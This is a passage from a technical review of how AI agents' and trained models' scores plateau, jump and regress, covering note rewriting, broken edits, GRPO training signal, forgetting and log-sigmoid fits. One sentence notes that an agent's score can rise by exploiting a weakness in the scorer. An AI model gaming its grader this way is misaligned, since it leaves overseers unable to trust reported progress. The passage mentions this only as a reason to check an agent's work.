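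| Plateau | Narrow exploration | Logs |
| Jump | Diagnosis of a heavily weighted part | Log of one run |
| Jump | Change of method | Logs |
| Regression | Repeated rewriting of notes | Experiment |
| Regression | Edits that break working parts | Logs |
| Regression | Early cost of a better method | Only proposed, from studies of people |

The radio scans provide the clearest case of a plateau with a known cause. After every scan, the agent has to report all transmitters, including those that have been silent for long periods. Without a history, all twelve systems scored 19.8 out of 90. When strong and weak models all stop at the same score, missing information is a more likely cause than missing ability. GPT-5.4's score of 46.2 with its full history confirms this here.

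Missing prerequisites are harder to test. The scoring rules of the Fermat task make some plateaus inevitable, but testing whether a particular agent is stuck because it lacks a prerequisite would require giving it the missing result and checking whether its score improves. Epoch AI ran a similar test with a strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers. The guide had a modest effect, which suggests that a lack of strategic advice explained at most part of that plateau.

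The feedback experiments by Tu and colleagues used short problems, and no equally clean test exists for long runs. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents learned little from the survival data, the only series in which they never see their score. But the survival data also contain misleading correlations, so the lack of a score may not be the reason.

One agent in that series ignored useful evidence it already had. In the fifteenth data set, it submitted the same three estimates for 28 of the 36 patient groups because the variables that define those groups were absent, even though earlier data sets had included such variables. The agent scored 0.005, practically the same as a forecast that treats all patients alike. Better feedback might have exposed the mistake, but the agent didn't need more data to avoid it.

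The evidence for narrow exploration is also indirect, because nobody has made some of the agents in EBR-bench try more types of deck and compared the results. Research on people makes the explanation plausible. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) describes plateaus as periods in which a learner has often mastered a strategy that works but isn't the best one. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* distinguishes such a plateau from an asymptote, a level that performance approaches but doesn't pass, because they take different methods to overcome.

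### Jumps, and dips that come before them

In the gravitational-wave run, the largest jump followed a diagnosis based on the component scores. The diagnosis may not have caused the jump, because the agent might have turned to the same component anyway. An experiment could test this by hiding the component scores in half of the runs and comparing how soon the agents start working on that component.

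Many jumps seem to follow a change of method, as when Opus 5 began to write programs in Model Auditor. Epoch AI's second guide offers some experimental support, since step-by-step instructions raised scores more than general advice did. But that experiment compared agents that had a method with agents that lacked it, so it didn't show what happens when an agent discovers one during a run.

There is evidence that a new method can lower a person's score before raising it. Someone who types with two fingers will probably be slower during the first weeks of touch-typing, even if they end up much faster. Gray and Lindstedt, in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017), reanalysed two classic studies of individual performance and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. According to a National Academies description of Gray's work, people discover a new method during the dip and use it successfully during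 the leap.

In a third study, Gray and Lindstedt used changepoint analysis, which searches a record for moments when performance shifts, to find periods worth a closer look. Dips are a sensible way to find such periods, but to know whether they predict leaps, we would also need to know how many dips weren't followed by one. Agents might go through similar dips when they replace a well-tuned program with a better design, but none of the comparisons here tests that.

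### Scores that rise and fall by luck

Chance alone can produce some jumps and regressions. Suppose every attempt at a game scores 20, 40, 60 or 80 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. After an 80, the next attempt averages 50 and is lower three times out of four. Anyone who looks only at the attempts that follow very high or very low scores will therefore see regressions or recoveries, an effect called regression to the mean.

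Most scores mix luck with lasting differences in skill. If the mean and spread of scores stay the same from one attempt to the next, a straight-line forecast is

expected next score = mean + r × (latest score − mean)

where r is the correlation between successive attempts. It is 0 when only luck matters and 1 when luck plays no part. With a mean of 50 and an r of 0.6, a score of 90 leads to an expected 74. A fall to about 74 is therefore unremarkable, but a fall to 20 deserves a look at the log.

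Choosing the best of many noisy scores creates false progress in the same way. In the NetHack case from the development of *EdgeBench*, the best of 311 submissions scored about 1,000 points above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 311 is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 350 points would be enough to produce this record without any improvement. One can test this by running the highest-scoring program many times on new games. If it does no better than the average submission, its high score was luck.

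A score can also rise because an agent exploits a weakness in the scorer, so a surprising jump is a reason to check the agent's work directly.

### Notes that make an agent worse

The best-supported cause of real regressions is the rewriting of an agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps such as email. A language model rewrote all of the agent's notes at every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no notes. The paper calls this "context collapse".

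This is a single case, but the change in the notes was so large that it convincingly explains the drop. The same paper's own method, ACE, edits separate entries in the notes instead of rewriting everything, which prevents a sudden collapse but doesn't make the notes useful. In *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% with ACE and 20.1% with its full history. On the radio scans, ACE added 0.02 points out of 90, while the full history added 26.4.

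Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested how rewriting notes affects a model's accuracy. They used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without notes. It was then given the correct solutions to turn into notes. The model still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds when it summarised all the solutions together, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated the notes after each puzzle.

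Regression to the mean can't explain why only one of the two procedures caused a decline, though it would make some decline likely because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had just solved. Both procedures used the same solutions, so the decline must have come from updating the notes piece by piece. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, piecemeal updates also led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than a single summary did.

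A larger repeat with 33 puzzles shows more clearly how selection affects such results:

| GPT-5.4, ten runs | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Notes after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Notes after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall in average accuracy from 55.1% to 38.5% is better evidence that the notes did harm than the right-hand column, in which a single round of notes appears to put a third of the puzzles out of reach. The set contains only puzzles that the model could solve without notes, and if the same ten runs determined the selection, the result of 33 of 33 without notes was guaranteed. Some of those puzzles could then go unsolved by chance, since a puzzle with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 35% chance of none in the next ten. The average accuracies avoid this problem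 because the selection came before both measurements.

More capable agents with full control of their notes also got worse after an initial improvement. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four models revise and delete notes as they liked over 400 steps:

| Model | No notes | Highest score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
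| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest score is the best of several noisy measurements, so some decline from it is expected. If the test had 50 puzzles, as the even percentages suggest, each score has a standard error of 6 to 7 points. GPT-5.5's 12-point drop could be partly luck, but the 22-point drops of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too large to dismiss as noise. Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without notes, so the later decline didn't always cancel the earlier benefit.

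Keeping the original records seems to avoid much of the damage. In another experiment, agents that could either keep raw records or summarise them mostly kept the raw records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise. Removing the option to summarise made no difference. Li and colleagues also found that full records did best on average in their games. But records grow with every task and will eventually exceed any context window.

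Notes explain only some of the failures of agents that use them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agents had solved in all three runs without it. An AI judge compared the failed and successful runs and traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a note the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the note was wrong. In others, it was valid but didn't apply to the task, or the agent misused it. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 171. Many of these could be due to chance, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task passes three times in a row about half the time and still fails one in five later attempts.

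### Edits that break working parts

When an agent keeps revising a program, its current score can fall because an edit breaks something that used to work. *EdgeBench* finds in its logs that weaker agents more often combine unrelated changes in one submission, while stronger agents tend to make one focused change and undo it if the score drops. Combining changes is a plausible explanation for regressions, because an agent that changes five things at once and loses points can't tell which change to undo. But weaker agents differ from stronger ones in many other ways, so a proper test would take one agent and limit it to a single change per submission in half of its runs.

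Agents can also spoil good work by overreacting to the latest feedback. In the sales series of *Continual Learning Bench*, after scoring 0.945, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York and made its forecast almost flat. Its next score was 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated demand and raised its 2039 forecast from 228 beds to 499. Asawa and colleagues interpret this as recent observations overriding what the agent had learned about long-term demand.

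Undoing every change that lowers the score would limit the harm from broken edits, but it would also discard a better method that lowers the score at first. An agent that works on files can keep its best version for submission and develop the new method in a separate copy.

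## Single problems followed while a model is trained

Plateaus, jumps and regressions also appear when training changes a model's weights. Training is in one respect easier to study than a long agent run, because researchers can stop at any step, have the model attempt the same problem hundreds of times and estimate its success rate. They have found that the success rate on some problems stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then rises quickly, and that a model can forget how to solve some problems while its average success rate is still rising.

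### Groups of failed attempts

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem in a batch, and a program scores them. Training then makes the better attempts in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of its group

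Many versions also divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in the group. Without that division, if one of 16 attempts succeeds and scores 1, its advantage is 15/16 and that of each failure is −1/16. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on the weights at that step.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, because the model couldn't solve any of the problems and every group consisted of failures. A stuck run like this can be identified from the number of groups with mixed results, but not from the average reward alone, because a flat reward is normal at the start of training.

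A very low success rate gives almost as little training signal as a rate of zero. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about one in seven groups of 16 attempts will contain both successes and failures. At 0.01%, about one in 625 will. But the other problems in the batch still change the weights, which can raise or lower the success rate on a problem that gives no signal of its own.

### Hundreds of steps near zero

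*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that it initially fails every time. The paper introduces DELTA, a benchmark of synthetic programming problems grouped into families. Its main experiment uses a family called HAS, based on the puzzle game Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Each HAS program must accept the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language for these puzzles, so the model could not have seen it before.

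The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. The family had 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Before training, the model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below roughly 0.02% but don't prove it was zero.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This partial-credit reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Finally, they used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed steeply to nearly 100%.

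Each step covered 48 problems with 16 attempts per problem, so the 450 steps contained about 346,000 attempts, or about 470 per training problem. The plateau still provided some signal, since even at a success rate of 0.5% the model would produce about four correct programs per step.

Each DELTA curve is an average over a whole family of problems, so it doesn't show any single problem. But an average over hundreds of problems can only rise this steeply if most of them improve at about the same time. One strategy probably solves nearly all the HAS problems, so the family behaves more like a single problem than a mixed benchmark.

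Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau. When they put earlier successful solutions back into the groups, the jump came sooner, but the rise after it was slower. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also made the jump come sooner, but training became less stable and the model often stuck to its wrong solution.

The warm-up didn't work on every family. On the harder PREPEND family, the share of passed test cases rose a little and levelled off, and the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. This curve would have looked much like the early part of the HAS curve, so a plateau near zero doesn't mean a jump will follow.

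A second experiment used programs that simulate bouncing balls, with 1,000 problems from each of six families. The model could already solve some of them, so it needed no warm-up. Its success rate stayed near zero until about step 200 and then jumped to about 70%. Sun and colleagues report similar jumps with other models, model sizes and subjects.

### Single problems in a toy network

In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) followed individual problems while training a toy model called CoNet and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. CoNet is a network of 800 points, each with 40 outgoing links. Each problem has a question point and an answer point, and an attempt succeeds if a random walk from the question reaches the answer within 20 steps. Training changes the probability of taking each link. All 128 problems share these probabilities,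 and Hu and colleagues can record every probability.

CoNet's average reward rose quickly for about 50 training steps and slowly after that. Hu and colleagues looked at a selection of problems that the network learned late, during the slow stage. Accuracy on each problem rose abruptly in an S-shaped curve, and the solution paths varied most in length at the same moment.

Hu and colleagues compare this peak to the fluctuations that physicists observe at a phase transition, such as the one at which liquid helium becomes superfluid. They also explain it more simply: almost all walks fail before the rise and almost all take the same route after it, so many different routes coexist only in between. A slower change between these states should also produce a peak, but a wider one. The peak therefore adds little evidence for anything like a phase transition beyond the steep rise itself.

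These steep rises on individual problems, while the average rose slowly, come from the toy network. Hu and colleagues found an S-shaped curve when they trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on one problem. When they trained it on many, its performance on some problems improved and then got worse.

The training method alone can produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose success depends on a single choice that the model gets right with probability p. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the size of the average update is proportional to p(1 − p), and so is the effect of an update on p. Together they give

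speed of improvement ∝ p² × (1 − p)²

At a success rate of 50%, the model improves about 640 times as fast as at 1%. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 3.6 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. On a chart this looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although the learning rule never changes and the model makes no sudden discovery.

### Steps in the loss of single tokens

Earlier studies of training found both sudden and smooth progress. In 2022, Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, begins to solve new ones. Sun and colleagues use the same word for the jumps in DELTA, although there the score on the training problems also stays near zero until the jump. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues followed language models through training and found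 smooth growth even on tasks where scores seem to jump between models of different sizes. The dispute over emergent abilities centres on such comparisons between sizes. In the same year, Michaud and colleagues showed with a toy network that smooth overall improvement can come from learning many separate tasks one after another.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such steps in models trained on ordinary text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and repeatedly measured its loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. For each token they fitted the curve

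loss at step a = final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The learning time τ is the step at which half the drop has happened, and λ sets how abrupt the drop is. In the typical curve, the loss stays high, falls within a limited interval and then stays low. The total loss over all tokens declines smoothly.

Wang and colleagues released one million of these token curves. The model never learns some of the tokens, and the fitting procedure allows for tokens whose loss rises. The median drop in loss is 0.815, which is smaller than the word "step" may suggest. A drop of that size multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.3, for example from 20% to 45%.

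A fitted S-curve always has a midpoint, even if the data decline gradually, so the fits alone don't prove that learning was sudden. Comparing three training runs with different random seeds gives better evidence. The loss on a given token fell at about the same time in all three, so the timing depends mostly on the token and not on chance.

As with tasks that jump at different times, the total loss falls fastest when the model is learning the most tokens. On real text, the model learns many tokens early and progressively fewer later, which makes the total loss follow a power law. Wang and colleagues reproduced how fast the total loss fell using only the learning times, assuming that every token's loss fell along a curve of the same shape. In four tests with small models on different data, R² was between 0.955 and 0.988.

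The researchers also changed the mix of difficulties directly, using arithmetic expressions of length 1 to 10. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last. With equal numbers of each length, the total loss fell in an almost straight line instead of following a power law. This experiment is more convincing than the fits to ordinary text because the researchers chose the distribution of difficulty.

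### Causes of the delays

Absent reward can cause a plateau because GRPO can't learn from a group in which every attempt has the same score. The HAS experiment supports this explanation. With the same model, problems and final reward, pass-or-fail training succeeded only after a warm-up with partial credit. Partial credit can give two failed programs different scores, so training can favour one that passes 60% of the tests over one that passes 40%.

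Absent reward can't explain the plateaus in token loss. When a model learns to predict text, every token in the training data produces a signal, however badly the model does. Wang and colleagues propose that a token becomes easy to predict only after the model has learned all the regularities it depends on, so that

learning time of a token ≈ latest learning time among the regularities it needs

Models learned common tokens before rare ones, tokens that need little context to predict before those that need a lot, and books and general web text before code. Part of this order could be due to exposure, since common tokens appear more often in training.

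Sun and colleagues tested the role of prerequisites. They trained the model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. One family, REGEX, involved recognising patterns of colours. The other, COMPR, involved reading the colours as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. After REGEX the model mastered nearly all of HAS, but after COMPR its success rate stayed low. The model evidently needed practice in something close to the missing skill, not just problems of similar difficulty. With that practice, it did not need the partial-credit warm-up.

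In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how easier problems can prepare a model for harder ones. In their task, the model gets a starting state and a list of moves and has to name the final state. It already knows how to carry out a single move but must learn which move to apply next. It gets a reward only if the final state is correct. With d possible states, guessing succeeds with probability 1/d, and these lucky successes teach the model almost nothing about the correct sequence. For long lists, the useful signal at the start of training shrinks exponentially with length.

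The theory then mixes lists of different lengths, each R times as long as the one before. Let C be roughly the longest list the model can learn without help from shorter ones. After it masters one length, the time before it reaches a 1% success rate on the next grows as follows, apart from factors that the two cases share:

large R: d^(C − 1)

moderate R: at most d^(C − 1 − C²/(C + R))

With C = 4 and R = 2, for instance, the exponent would fall from 3 to at most 1/3. Once success on the longer lists reaches 1%, mastery follows quickly in both cases, taking time at most proportional to the list's length, apart from the same factors. Large gaps in difficulty therefore lead to long plateaus and sudden jumps, while small gaps lead to steady progress.

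In this theory the model keeps improving during a plateau. Training on the short lists keeps making its selection of moves more reliable, even after its score on them has almost reached the maximum, but its score on the longer lists doesn't rise until the selection is reliable enough. The theorems apply to a one-layer network with a very large number of states, so they don't forecast the behavior of any real model. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers with different numbers of digits. Progress was steady when the mixture included every intermediate size, but when it left large gaps, the models made no progress on the longer multiplications for long periods and then either jumped or stayed at a plateau. This result also supports DELTA's finding of plateaus and jumps, in a different task.

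A model can also stay on a plateau while it earns plenty of reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes models that learn to reach a goal square. With some mixtures of training environments, a model used a simple strategy that favoured the top left corner for a long time, then quickly changed to a better one. Not every training run went through all the intermediate strategies. Here the reward for a mediocre strategy is enough to keep the model on it for a while, so more reward for partial success wouldn't necessarily help.

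Interference occurs when learning one task holds back another. Schaul and colleagues described a version of it in *Ray Interference* (2019). A reinforcement learner produces its own training data, so a task it already performs fairly well yields more successes and more learning signal. If improving at this task makes the shared network worse at another, learning the second task is delayed. The learner then passes through a series of plateaus and learns one task at a time, even when it could have learned several together.

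These explanations lead to different predictions about what will help with a stuck problem. If interference is the cause, training on that problem alone should help. If a prerequisite is missing, adding related easier problems should help more. If all attempts earn the same reward, partial credit should restore progress without any new problems. The HAS experiments tested partial credit and related problems separately, and both helped. A plateau can therefore have more than one remedy, and if one works, its absence wasn't necessarily the only cause.

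### Forgetting while the average rises

In CoNet, Hu and colleagues can trace forgetting to specific conflicts. Two problems may pass through the same point but require different links from there. Suppose the model takes problem A's link with probability x and problem B's link otherwise. If it takes the correct link, it solves A 80% of the time and B 40% of the time.

| Probability x of taking A's link | Success on A | Success on B | Average |
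|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 0% | 40% |

Training that maximises the average will raise x to 1. The average improves steadily from 30% to 40%, while the model loses the ability to solve B. Once B's success rate is zero, every attempt in its groups fails, so training on B can no longer move the model back towards solving it.

Unlike CoNet, a language model can avoid this conflict because its context still contains the original question. It can take different next steps for A and B even if its work on them looks similar so far. Interference occurs only to the extent that its weights process the two situations alike. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also showed accuracy on single problems that rose and then fell, but nobody could observe the conflicts inside it as in CoNet. The explanation for the language model is therefore only a plausible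 analogy.

The model's test scores provide independent evidence of forgetting. Hu and colleagues tested it on 512 of its training problems and on Minerva, a set of maths problems it was not trained on. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 128 attempts (pass@128).

| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
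| Training problems, pass@1 | 43.7 | 50.2 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| Training problems, pass@128 | 82.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Minerva, pass@1 | 23.9 | 26.1 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Minerva, pass@128 | 66.6 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 64.9 | 64.4 |

On Minerva, pass@1 rose by 2 points between steps 200 and 1,800, while pass@128 fell by 5.4. For any single problem, pass@128 can only fall if the success rate per attempt falls, so the model must have become worse at some Minerva problems while its average success rate was rising. The standard errors of the pass@128 scores are only 0.4 to 0.5 points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the drop. Pass@128 showed no such decline on the training problems, but gains on some of them could have cancelled losses on others.

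The Minerva result resembles a finding by Yue and colleagues (2025). They argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at what it could already do, because the original model does as well or better when both get many attempts. On Minerva, the original model also had a higher pass@128 than the trained one (66.6 against 64.4). In the HAS experiment, by contrast, training raised pass@128 from 0% to about 100%. Training seems to add or remove abilities depending on the problems and the rewards, so neither result shows what reinforcement learning does in general.

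Individual forgotten problems are harder to identify, because a problem can look forgotten by chance. Hu and colleagues collected training problems that the model had failed in 40 consecutive attempts at step 600. They kept those with at least three successes in 96 further attempts, 32 each from the original model, step 100 and step 600. A problem that the model solved 5% of the time throughout training would still have a 13% chance of 40 failures in a row, and would average nearly five successes in the next 96 attempts. Some of the problems they kept may therefore never have been forgotten.

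Hu and colleagues then trained the model on correct solutions to these problems using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text. The average reward dropped sharply, but it quickly returned to nearly its earlier level when reinforcement learning resumed. This suggests that the fine-tuning had disrupted the model's abilities without erasing them, since relearning everything would probably have taken much longer.

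Fine-tuning near step 100 helped instead. At step 1,800, this model's pass@128 on Minerva was 67.8, compared with 64.4 after ordinary training. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between harm and benefit to timing alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the harmful fine-tuning also used fewer solutions (798 rather than 3,933), selected by different criteria, and had a higher learning rate.

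### Agents with fixed weights

An agent whose weights stay fixed can't forget in this way. If its score falls during a run, a fresh copy of the model still has all its original abilities, so the cause must be its context, notes, files or surroundings, or chance. Notes that make an agent worse have a similar effect, but someone can delete them, whereas forgetting in the weights affects every later run until further training repairs it.

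A lack of reward is only partly a problem for such agents. GRPO gets no training signal from 16 failures with equal scores, but an agent may learn a lot from them if it can read the error messages. Even a bare "wrong" can rule out an approach. An agent that gets no details about its failures is closer to a model in training, so partial credit should help it for much the same reason as in the HAS warm-up.

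Prerequisites carry over more directly from training to agent runs. If an agent needs a certain lemma to prove a theorem, it can't prove the theorem until it has the lemma, whether in its weights or in a file. But the training studies don't show how long an agent will take to get there. The HAS plateau lasted roughly 470 attempts per problem, and what the model learned from one problem helped on others through the shared weights. A single agent run offers far less opportunity for this, although the agent can reason about each failure and change its approach immediately.

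## A model of uneven tasks with a smooth average, and how well single curves can be predicted

*EdgeBench* derives its log-sigmoid from a theory of how agents make progress. In this theory, an agent solves a task piece by piece, and the pieces it has solved help it solve the others. Under certain assumptions, single tasks then advance in jumps while the average over many tasks rises smoothly. The theory plausibly explains plateaus and jumps, but other explanations fit the averages about as well. Forecasts are accurate for averages but much less reliable for single tasks.

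### How solved units help to solve the rest

A score unit is the smallest piece of a task that earns points by itself, such as one hidden test or one proof. In the theory, each unit is either solved or unsolved. Let x be the share of the attainable points that the agent has earned, from 0 to 1.

Solving one unit can make others easier. A proved lemma shortens later proofs, and a program that runs makes debugging possible. The theory assumes that an agent's chance of solving a given unit in the next moment is proportional to the help that unit gets from all the units already solved.

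Suppose a task has ten equal units, and each solved unit helps every unsolved one equally. With one unit solved, there are 1 × 9 = 9 helping pairs. With five solved there are 25, and with nine solved there are 9 again. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. The number of pairs is proportional to x(1 − x), so

growth rate of x = β × x × (1 − x)

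where β sets the speed. Not every pair of units has to be equally strong for this to hold. The help flowing from the solved part to the unsolved part only has to depend on how many points each part contains, not on which units they are. This condition is called even mixing here.

The growth rate applies to logarithmic time because ByteDance assumes, rather than measures, that harder parts of a task need disproportionately more searching. If the first level of difficulty takes an hour and each later level takes twice as long as the one before, the agent finishes successive levels after 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours. Each further level roughly doubles the total time, so steady progress through the levels looks steady on a logarithmic axis. *EdgeBench* notes that tasks with a fixed rhythm, such as daily data updates, may need a different time axis.

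The growth rule is easiest to solve using the odds, x/(1 − x). Under the rule, the logarithm of the odds rises at the constant rate β in logarithmic time, which gives

x / (1 − x) = (t / t_mid)^β

With β = 1, the odds double whenever the elapsed time doubles. Solving for x and multiplying by the ceiling gives the log-sigmoid that ByteDance fits to its averages:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

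### Plateaus and jumps on a single task

The smooth formula describes a task with very many small units. With only a few, the same rule produces steps. Take a task with four units worth 25 points each, a β of 1 and even mixing. The agent solves its next unit at the rate

β × (share solved) × (number of units unsolved)

which is 0.75 with one unit solved, 1 with two and 0.75 with three. The average waits, in logarithmic time, are 1.33, 1 and 1.33, so each wait typically multiplies the elapsed time by 3.8, 2.7 and 3.8. If the agent solves the first unit after 10 minutes, it will typically solve the second after 38 minutes, the third after 1 hour 43 minutes and the fourth after six and a half hours. The score stands at 75 for almost five hours, although nothing has gone wrong and the learning rule has not changed.

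The waits are random, so runs of the same task can differ widely. Among runs that reach 75 points after 1 hour 43 minutes, a quarter solve the last unit within about the next 50 minutes, while another quarter still haven't solved it at hour ten. In a task with 100 small units, most of this variation cancels out.

Unequal weights make the steps larger. The theory measures this by the sum of the squared weights, where each weight is a unit's share of the points. The sum is 0.01 for 100 equal units and 0.5 for two equal ones. A task with one unit worth 70 points and three worth 10 each has a sum of 0.52, so by this measure it is about as coarse as a task with two equal units. The gravitational-wave run roughly fits the theory, since its largest jump came from the component with the largest weight. But that component improved over several submissions, whereas a score unit in the theory changes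 from unsolved to solved in a single step.

Bottlenecks cause a different kind of delay. Suppose the first solved unit of a ten-unit task helps only one other unit, which must be solved before the remaining eight become accessible. Only one helping pair is then open, instead of the nine there would be if the first unit helped all the others. If the pairs are equally strong, the second gain takes nine times as long on average in logarithmic time, so a wait of one doubling of the elapsed time becomes nine doublings, a factor of 512. In practice the agent would look stuck near the start. A bottleneck in the middle of a task, between two groups of closely related units, would instead produce a plateau after the first group.

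The theory does not explain how an agent earns its first points. The growth rate is 0 when x is 0, so a task that starts at zero stays there. Adding a unit that carries no points, such as a program that compiles, does not solve this, because under even mixing units help in proportion to their points. The simple formula therefore does not cover a long stretch at zero followed by a first success, which is one of the most striking shapes in the records.

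### Regressions and differences between tasks

The theory cannot produce regressions, because a solved unit stays solved by definition. That suits best-so-far scores, but real agents break things that used to work.

The average follows a single log-sigmoid only if the tasks also have nearly the same midpoint and speed. The published scores don't support a common midpoint. GLM-5.1 reached its final score on the Schemathesis task within two hours, but on the task of ordering 1,000 elements it passed half its final score only between hours four and six.

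*EdgeBench* includes an identity that shows why such differences matter. Let X be the average of x over all tasks. Then

average of x(1 − x) = X(1 − X) − variance of x across tasks

If all tasks have the same speed β, the average score X grows at β times the mean of x(1 − x), where x is the score on each task. A single log-sigmoid requires growth of β × X(1 − X), so it fits only if the variance of scores across tasks is close to zero. If two tasks both score 0.5, the variance is zero and both x(1 − x) and X(1 − X) equal 0.25. If one scores 0.2 and the other 0.8, X is still 0.5, but the mean of x(1 − x) falls to 0.16. If one scores 0 and the other 1, the mean is zero.

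The score on an all-or-nothing task is always 0 or 1, so the left side is always zero for these tasks. Their average can still rise smoothly, as it did for the four tasks that each jumped once at a different hour. The smoothness then comes entirely from the spread of the jump times. The β of a log-sigmoid fitted to that average measures how widely the jump times are spread and gives no information about how solved units help with unsolved ones.

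Tasks with gradual progress can mislead in a similar way. In the next table, half the tasks have a midpoint of one hour and the other half have a midpoint of four hours, all with a β of 2. The last row shows a single log-sigmoid with a midpoint of two hours and a β of 1.5.

| Hours | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a midpoint of 1 hour | 20 | 50 | 80 | 94 | 98 |
| Tasks with a midpoint of 4 hours | 2 | 6 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
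| Average | 11 | 28 | 50 | 72 | 89 |
| Single log-sigmoid | 11 | 26 | 50 | 74 | 89 |

The single curve stays within two points of the average, but neither its midpoint nor its steepness matches that of any task. ByteDance accepts that when midpoints differ widely, the fitted constants only summarise the mix of tasks. A change in the mix could then change β even if the agent stayed the same.

### Rival curves and rival mechanisms

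The three other S-shaped curves that fit the averages almost as well as the log-sigmoid correspond to different explanations of progress. On a logarithmic time scale, each curve grows fastest at a particular fraction of its ceiling.

| Curve | Typical error (points) | Fastest growth | Associated process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | At 50% | Solved units help with unsolved ones |
| Log-probit | 0.398 | At 50% | Difficulties follow a bell curve in log time |
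| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | At 37% | Growth weakens as the system matures, as in tumours |
| Weibull | 0.404 | At 63% | Repeated independent attempts |

The errors are too similar to decide between the mechanisms, and ByteDance calls its choice a "mechanistic preference, not an empirical exclusion". ByteDance suggests that the point of fastest growth could distinguish some of the curves, but that point comes early. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, about 70% of a ceiling of 55 and already past all three candidate points. Locating the point of fastest growth also requires knowing the ceiling, which each formula estimates differently.

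ByteDance's main argument for its mechanism is that continuous runs beat repeated fresh starts with the same total time. This is good evidence against pure repetition, but it doesn't show that solved units help each other as the theory assumes. Suppose each task needs a fixed number of uninterrupted hours, and the agent scores nothing on it before then. Continuous runs would do much better because a restart loses all the work so far, but there would be no solved units to help each other. If the logarithms of the required times were normally distributed across tasks, the average score would follow a log-probit curve.

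An agent with no memory can produce an exact log-sigmoid. In the earlier example of problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of solving a problem within k independent attempts is k/(k + 1). This equals 1/(1 + 1/k), the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, a midpoint of one attempt and a β of 1. The Weibull curve, which ByteDance associates with repeated attempts, applies to a single task with a fixed success rate. Over a varied set of tasks, the better fit of the log-sigmoid is not evidence of learning.

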